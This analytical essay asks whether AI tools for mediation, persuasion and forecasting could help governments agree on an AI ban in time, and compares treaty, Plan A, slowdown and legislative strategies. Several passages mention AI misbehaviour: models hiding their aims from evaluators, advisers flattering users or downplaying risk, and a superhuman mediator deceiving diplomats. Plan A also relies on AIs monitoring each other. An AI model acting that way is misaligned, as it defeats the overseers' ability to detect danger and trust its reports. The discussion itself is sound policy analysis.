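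The AI tool that would help a ban most, one that verifies compliance, may also be the last to arrive. The nuclear test ban talks stalled over inspections, so AI that could check for underground tests without exposing military secrets might have saved years, while AI that drafted treaties faster would have saved little time. Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses do.

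### Mediation

The best-known test of AI mediation is a 2024 study of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that try to express the group's common ground.
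3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winner or a few of the top drafts.
5. The members criticise the statement they like best, and the system revises it.

According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while people took several minutes. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

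Agreeing on a statement about the voting age is much easier than agreeing on a treaty. The participants weren't giving anything up, and nobody had to check whether they kept their word. They could also endorse a vague statement without harm, whereas vague wording in a treaty lets each side interpret it differently, as Germany did when it argued that a ban on poison gas projectiles didn't cover gas cylinders.

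The simulated election also works poorly for two rivals. If America and China rank the drafts in opposite orders, there is no majority to break the tie. Adding sixty smaller countries would produce a winner, but neither great power would have to accept it. An earlier version of the system could instead choose the draft that left its most dissatisfied member least dissatisfied. This is closer to what a treaty needs, but it rewards members for exaggerating their dissatisfaction, which diplomats know how to do.

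In a more recent experiment, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave people who were actually in dispute an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. Its apparent advantage at helping people find deals that benefited both sides was only marginally significant. Because the human mediators were novices, we also can't infer how AI would compare with an experienced diplomat.

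AI mediators can handle far more opinions than a human mediator can, but people still have to read the results and respond. *Habermolt* (2026) explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to get around this limit. Governments could use a similar system to explore possible terms for a ban quickly, but legislators would still have to decide whether to ratify them.

### Persuasion

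The evidence for superhuman persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

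The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Extra points for AI |
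|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI reply about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

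This suggests that AI could already do a lot to change public opinion about a ban, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could change a rival government's position. A diplomat follows instructions from home, has advisers who look for flaws in arguments, and can take weeks to answer. AI would also lose much of its speed advantage in a face-to-face meeting.

Opponents of a ban can use persuasive AI as well as supporters can. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most capable AI could come to matter more than having the stronger case. If both sides had equally good AI, the advantage would probably cancel out. If only opponents had such AI, supporters would be in the position of the debaters. AI companies can use their best models before anyone else, and many of them would lose a lot of money under a ban.

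Negotiation tools could also help opponents of a ban. Companies could use them to agree on a joint lobbying campaign, and countries could use them to form a bloc that refuses to sign. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help people plan a coup. Monitoring is more useful to supporters, because a ban depends on it and opponents can refuse to take part.

### Forecasts and advice

Even a government that can resist persuasion might want a good forecast. AI could estimate how soon a rival will be able to build dangerous AI, or how likely that rival is to break an agreement.

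Researchers often grade forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If you give an event a 70% chance and it happens, you score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites results in which superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. Leading models scored 0.122 when they could see a human crowd's forecasts on some questions, and 0.136 when they couldn't.

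Those models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. But progress in general ability might not help where governments most need help. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) claims in its subtitle that more capable language models make worse forecasts when it matters most.

The bigger problem for a ban is that nobody can build a track record of predicting whether superintelligence will destroy humanity. An AI could earn trust by correctly predicting elections, chip production and next year's test scores, and still be wrong about something that has never happened.

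In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers could help people coordinate. They would need reliable ways of finding the truth, and different advisers and their users would need to be able to trust each other's reasoning. If runaway AI development is dangerous, such advisers would tell everyone so, and each government would know that its rivals were getting the same advice.

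That shared knowledge could help if the race is like Carlsmith's stag hunt. If AI advisers in Washington and Beijing independently concluded that a race was too dangerous, each government would have more reason to expect restraint from the other. But if both advisers had been trained on much the same text, their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

Goldhaber doesn't assume that the advisers would recommend a ban, and he opposes building them to recommend one, because nobody could then trust their advice. He also lists several ways the idea could fail. For example, advisers might flatter their users, AI companies might make their advisers play down catastrophic risks, or wise advisers might take longer to build than clever ones.

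### Which abilities come first?

Some of the AI abilities that could help people agree on a ban have come early, but perhaps not the ones a ban most needs. AI has surpassed elite debaters at persuasion by text, and it seems to be at least a competent mediator for small groups. But confidential monitoring isn't ready, and nobody has shown that AI can get rival states to agree to something either of them badly wants to avoid. Meanwhile, AI is already doing part of AI research.

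Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate AI research much earlier than it can do the work that safety requires. One reason to share this worry is that a program can check many research results within minutes, while a treaty may take years to negotiate and decades to show whether it works. Companies also have an obvious reason to automate their own research, but less reason to build AI that helps with arms control, because few customers need it.

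*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes the point when AI can do strong research and engineering by itself as a natural deadline for preparing safety and governance measures. AI can help bring about a ban only if, by then, it has become capable of helping and governments have tested it, learned to trust it and used it to reach an agreement.

People can influence which AI abilities arrive first. In a note on international AI projects, Forethought argues for speeding up helpful abilities, such as forecasting, relative to dangerous ones. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* encourages people to develop and spread such tools quickly, though it warns that the field isn't mature.

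Some people have expected that, by default, AI will help people coordinate before it becomes too dangerous. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, which its author calls a musing, suggests that AI could transform the way people share and use information before it causes an intelligence explosion. The argument is that language models are good at gathering and summarising information, and that these abilities probably won't extend to bioengineering or hacking. The prediction about hacking has already proved wrong. One reader replied that people have worked hard on coordination problems for a very long time, so AI may solve them last.

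### Better coordination first

In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Raymond Douglas makes a more ambitious case for helping society first. He argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, they will probably do so because they reasoned badly, couldn't cooperate or couldn't steer their institutions. If AI made them good enough at all three, they could avoid nearly all catastrophes of their own making and put off the alignment problem for as long as they needed.

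Douglas thinks people could get much more out of the models they already have. Tools that everyone needs, such as help with understanding the news, might not require more capable AI. International negotiation might require more capable models, but only a few people would have to use them. He accepts that the plan fails if AI progress is too fast, and that some disagreements come from different values rather than mistakes. For example, someone with a dying child might knowingly accept a dangerous AI race in the hope of a cure.

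Better tools could also strengthen individual groups without helping them cooperate with each other. One commenter asks why AI wouldn't produce a few well-organised factions, each at peace internally but still in conflict with the others. An AI that made the American and Chinese governments each more united and efficient might do nothing to help them agree on a ban.

Another commenter compares language models to the internet. Someone in 1980 who heard about both would probably have expected the internet to do more for cooperation and sensible decisions, but it didn't help much with either. The commenter expects current models to have similarly mixed effects, but is more optimistic about AI that is much better than the best human experts at negotiation and politics. Douglas replies that AI may already be superhuman at some parts of coordination, and that people could prepare for better systems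 by testing weaker ones now.

If the commenter is right, the largest gains would come late, perhaps after AI had also become dangerous. Trust would then become a problem, because an AI that could outwit the best diplomats could also deceive them. The commenter warns that it might be hard to build one that visibly isn't helping its developers, and those developers would have an enormous stake in the result of talks about a ban. A Chinese delegation would have little reason to accept a mediator built in San Francisco, however good its record.

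Governments could avoid much of this problem by using AI only for work they can check. Diplomats can read a proposed clause and judge it for themselves, no matter who built the AI that wrote it. They can't check a confidential audit of a rival's data centre in the same way, because the audit is designed to keep the evidence hidden from them.

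## Which strategies depend on these claims?

An AI mediator can help governments agree on a ban only if AI gets good at diplomacy before it gets dangerous. Some strategies for dealing with advanced AI rely on events happening in that order, while others would work just as well if they didn't. In late 2026, people were debating four in particular:

- halt AI development now by treaty, as MIRI proposes;
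- let AI reach the level of the best human experts, then hold it there under a deal between the United States and China, as the AI Futures Project proposes in its "Plan A";
- slow down without stopping, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to require;
- outlaw superintelligence permanently, as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

### Halt now by treaty

The best argument for halting now is that nobody knows how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous, and we can halt without knowing. A treaty that forbids training anything close to today's best models doesn't depend on AI passing through a human-level stage or on AI's help.

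Soares distrusts the AI help with alignment that other strategies count on. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says that people who work with AI on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He suspects that nothing like modern methods can safely produce a superintelligence, and he expects people to push ahead anyway.

The AI Futures Project calls a near-total shutdown "Plan S". It is sympathetic to the plan, but thinks such an agreement would be hard for governments to reach and unstable afterward. People would give up most of the wealth and medicine that new AI might bring, and every year they would have new reason to ask whether the ban was still necessary. MIRI accepts that under its treaty people would lose some benefits of AI and the United States would lose its technological lead. It considers these losses smaller than the danger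 of a race.

The treaty also depends completely on agreement between states, and their leaders would have to agree before they have seen the worst that AI can do.

### Stop at the level of the best experts

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announces a long scenario, published in July 2026, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation and not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, explains the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It has four principles:

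- Governments prohibit the rapid improvement that would come from automating AI research.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Many companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that nobody gets an overwhelming lead.
- If the deal breaks down, governments destroy the computers built since it began.

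Under the plan, the countries stop in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", which can do what the best human experts do, but faster and more cheaply. Companies run enormous numbers of copies, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The government pays everyone a dividend from the new wealth, which gives voters a reason to keep supporting the deal.

The pause is supposed to provide the workforce for solving alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. If they didn't, the pause could continue indefinitely.

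Of the four strategies, Plan A depends most on a lasting human-level stage. It requires AI that can do alignment research but that people can still control, and it requires keeping AI at that level for years. AI's skills improve unevenly, so this AI would probably be superhuman in many respects, and someone would have to make sure that none of those strengths was dangerous by itself.

Plan A has some protection against this. It restricts automated AI research long before the pause, so the developers should approach expert level in small steps. They would also have separately trained AIs monitor each other. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

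Critics' most common political objection is that neither America nor China would sign. Mowshowitz quotes commentators who expect America to insist on locking in its superiority and China to refuse. He replies that agreements often look impossible until leaders want them badly enough. The plan itself gives only a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen.

They also describe what could happen without a deal. In their Plan B, the United States tries to sabotage foreign projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D everyone races. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had already published a similar list in 2025, ranging from a Plan A with strong international agreement to a Plan E in which almost nobody with influence makes a serious effort.

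Plans lower on either list involve less agreement between states, so AI help matters more. A company with a three-month lead can't do ten years of alignment research in that time unless AI does nearly all of it, and Kokotajlo considers three months absurdly short even with expert AI help. Greenblatt likes the AI Futures Project's plan partly because a worse version of it would still be useful. He thinks verification and openness alone would achieve a lot.

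### Enforcement that starts weak

AI can do little to enforce Plan A when the deal begins. The two governments would have to rely on declarations, inspectors and monitoring devices, backed by the threat of destroying each other's new computers. Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres, which countries could declare, hold about 99% of the compute relevant to AI. He says the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

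That leaves 1%. If the world has 20 million AI chips, 1% is 200,000, or about twice as many as Fithian thinks it took to train Astra. A secret project would first have to gather those chips from many owners without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo argues that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This argument is good while the open projects are advancing but weaker after they pause, because the secret project then only has to keep making progress. It could also read all their published research.

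Plan A uses the threat of destruction to deal with the chips that countries pile up during a pause. If the deal collapsed after some years, they might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as when it began, and the new race would be faster than the one they avoided. The plan therefore gives each country a way to destroy the other's new data centres, such as a remote off-switch. Countries could also build them abroad, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz doubts that Canadian voters would agree to this.

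Enforcement gets much stronger as AI improves. AI systems can read records and watch other AIs for signs of deception. In the scenario, there are lie detectors in 2037 that work reliably on AIs and people, so a government would need a good reason for refusing to let its officials take the test.

But a lie detector invented in 2037 can't catch someone who cheats in 2031, so the deal has to survive its early years with the weakest enforcement it will ever have. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential verification systems don't exist yet. Some of the core work hasn't started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Friedman adds that both countries would still have to trust the inspectors, the initial declarations of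 compute and whoever settles disputes.

Later enforcement has its own weaknesses. A lie detector wouldn't reveal a dangerous AI that sincerely believed it was safe. Even a perfect monitoring system can only show that chips are missing. Someone still has to decide whether that is a clerical error or the first sign of a secret project, and risk the whole deal on that judgment.

Plan A in effect depends on enforcement improving faster than cheating gets easier. In Gan's model of a pause, halving the price of monitoring extended the pause from 19 months to almost 32. A less detailed summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), says the plan assumes about ten years will pass before people can hide compute so that nobody can track it. With a deal in 2029, that period would end in 2039. If alignment took much longer than planned, the "indefinite" pause would have to continue when it was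 hardest to enforce.

### Slow down without stopping

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that AI companies must slow down enough for risk prevention to keep up. It also makes the best case for not stopping. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Every year of delay could mean a similar loss for many other families.

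On 30 November, Dario Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), its main elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The most novel is the speed limit, which would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

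In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. If companies applied the 60–90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, the median delay would be about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain. All these figures are very uncertain.

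Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if American companies spent their entire lead on safety, they would use it up long before Lifland thinks the work would be done.

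Amodei proposes lengthening the lead. He wants Congress to pass three bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely. This might work, but it could also make China less willing to negotiate if the lead turned out to be too short.

His strategy depends on tests revealing danger before a model can do great harm, and on companies using AI well in safety work. It doesn't require AI to stay at human level for years. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he has called AI the best tool for defending against carelessly built or misused AI. A 90-day wait is valuable if evaluators can find the problem in that time, but they may find nothing if a model can hide its aims until it no longer needs to.

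Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a related criticism from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also at the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a particular model will be, so official approval could make a dangerous company look safe. Limits on how much compute companies can use for research wouldn't require such judgements.

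Other critics doubt that companies will follow through. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because only the company knows when it originally planned to start. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the one federal bill the company has backed contained little of what Amodei's essay recommends. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the draft, which set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

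Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". These are different objections, and Mowshowitz wants him to separate them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Amodei would support a pause that every country joined, his disagreement with MIRI is mostly about whether countries can agree to one. If he would oppose even that pause, they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting.

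### Outlaw superintelligence

Sanders compares the AI race to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough. His bill with Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI.

The pause would have more effect than the permanent ban at first, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. The pause would also be easier to end, since it would last only until Congress passed federal safety rules, even weak ones. After that, only the ban would remain, and enforcing it would require a measurable limit on development.

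The case for the bill is that America can act without waiting for other countries. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. He says Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart research only as fast as America needed to avoid losing.

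Congress can't ban AI in China, so an American ban would gain some time, but other countries would eventually catch up. A permanent ban is also more restrictive than a pause. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, Congress would have to repeal the ban before anyone in America could use the discovery.

### What each strategy needs

| Strategy | A lasting human-level stage? | Help from limited AI? | Agreement between states? |
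|---|---|---|---|
| Halt by treaty | No | No, though it could help inspectors | Yes, from the start |
| Plan A | Yes, for years | A little at first, then a great deal | Yes, though America could begin alone |
| Amodei's slowdown | Partly, because tests must reveal danger in time | Yes, for safety research and defence | No, but time may run out without it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No | No | Not to begin, but probably to last |

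The strategies that depend least on AI passing through a limited stage need governments to act soonest. A treaty that halts AI now doesn't need a warning from AI, but its supporters have to convince leaders without one. Plan A gives leaders more time and evidence, but only if AI development provides them.

### A timing test

If governments wait for convincing evidence before they negotiate a ban, the ban arrives in time only if:

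time to negotiate + time to set up verification < time from convincing evidence to dangerous AI

The fastest treaty considered earlier took nine months to negotiate, and the median took three and a half years. According to the summary of Plan A, verification technology would take one to two years to develop. A fast ban would therefore take 9 + 12 = 21 months, and a typical one would take 42 + 24 = 66 months.

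The date when AI will become dangerous is harder to predict. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, while the default in his team's scenario is superintelligence in 2030. The team also expects AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election, so governments might not be convinced until about then.

| Governments convinced | AI dangerous | Time available | Fast ban (21 months) | Typical ban (66 months) |
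|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 24 months | 3 months early | 42 months late |
| End of 2026 | End of 2030 | 48 months | 27 months early | 18 months late |
| End of 2028 | Mid-2030 | 18 months | 3 months late | 48 months late |
| End of 2028 | End of 2028 | None | 21 months late | 66 months late |

Small changes can reverse some of these results. If engineers develop verification while diplomats negotiate, the typical ban takes 42 months instead of 66. In the second row, the ban then arrives six months early instead of 18 months late. Governments could save more time by starting with inspectors and cameras and adding better methods later.

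Modest slowdowns can matter too. In the third row, the fast ban comes three months too late. If the danger comes from AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, the 60–90-day wait would add 3.5 to 5 months by Lifland's estimate, just enough for that ban to arrive in time. A typical ban in that row is four years late, so the same wait would make no useful difference. Amodei's slowdown could therefore be valuable alongside fast negotiations, but it is a poor substitute for them.

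A pause would add more. If America stopped for a year before any rival caught up, the fast ban in the third row would arrive nine months early. Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards is attractive because the talks would take as long as before, but the most advanced companies wouldn't get closer to danger during them.

Longer verification has the opposite effect. If worldwide enforcement takes three years, which Friedman finds implausibly short, the total is 45 months even with nine-month talks. The fast ban then succeeds only in the second row, with three months to spare.

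The test also depends on what convinces people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is unsure whether superintelligence is close. He suggests that people who disagree about this choose triggers in advance, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and seriously consider a pause if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but points out that people have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

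Some of Buterin's triggers might also come too late. An AI that can start a super-pandemic is already dangerous, so governments that waited for one would have no time to prepare. Better triggers would be abilities that usually come before the dangerous ones, if anyone could identify them. For example, governments could act when AI first does a certain share of AI research, instead of waiting to see what that research produces.

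### If AI can skip human level

The last row of the table shows what happens if AI skips the limited stage, or passes through it too quickly for governments to respond. The convincing evidence then arrives at the same time as the danger, so even the fastest negotiators can't succeed.

Suppose a ban attempted now has a 30% chance of succeeding, because few leaders are convinced. After a clear warning it would have a 60% chance, provided there was still time. If the chance of a warning in time is 80%, waiting has a 48% chance of success and is better than trying now. If it is only 40%, waiting has a 24% chance, and trying now is better. Attempting a ban both now and later would be better still, unless the first failure used up support that the second attempt needed.

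So someone who stops believing in a human-level stage should favour an early ban more, even if nothing else about bans has changed. They should also favour Plan A less, because developers can plan to stop at that stage only if it exists. If AI's next big improvement could take it from clearly limited to clearly dangerous, developers would have to stop well before expert level, which is closer to MIRI's treaty.

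Conversely, if AI seems likely to be useful and manageable for ten years, an early ban gives up much of the benefit for little extra safety. Developers would have time to study each model, and governments to negotiate after seeing real evidence. Amodei's approach would then look much better, though someone would still have to notice when the ten years were nearly over.

People can influence whether there is a long human-level stage, and Plan A's restrictions on automated research are partly an attempt to create one that might not exist otherwise. This weakens the objection that the plan relies on good luck. But governments would have to impose the restrictions before automated research took off, so Plan A also needs early action, though less than a complete halt would.

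### Where governments and companies stood in December 2026

At the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, President Trump called AI "almost completely good". ABP Live's *APEC Summit* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and saying that America won't let anything control or stifle superintelligence. All four strategies therefore face opposition from the White House, and the two that begin with a treaty face the most.

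Congress may be more sympathetic. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Those leaders may not support a ban, though, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house.

China's president, Xi Jinping, sounded much more open to cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says he called for the United States and China to address the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. But Xi didn't propose a ban. The day before, he had asked Asia-Pacific countries to cooperate more on AI as a source of growth, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. That same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced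 chips to China and on Chinese companies renting them in other countries.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that earlier meetings between the two leaders produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. In Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted more cooperation on AI, farm products and energy, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп* (in Bulgarian). The agreement on communication is much weaker than any of the treaties above, but it resembles the first stage of MIRI's treaty, which begins with transparency and building confidence.

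The United Nations can't overcome American opposition. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so either can veto a binding resolution. In 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it, but neither can make a country stop. They could still help by giving governments a shared account of the evidence, which might shorten later negotiations.

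Anthropic has made the most detailed proposal of any leading company for slowing AI development, but it does not propose stopping. Common Dreams says the proposal goes further than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. One start-up founder objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. Meanwhile, Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

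Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. None of the accounts of their Shenzhen meeting mentions talks to limit AI development. If such talks don't start soon, the fast ban in the first row of the timing table will lose its three spare months by the end of March 2027.
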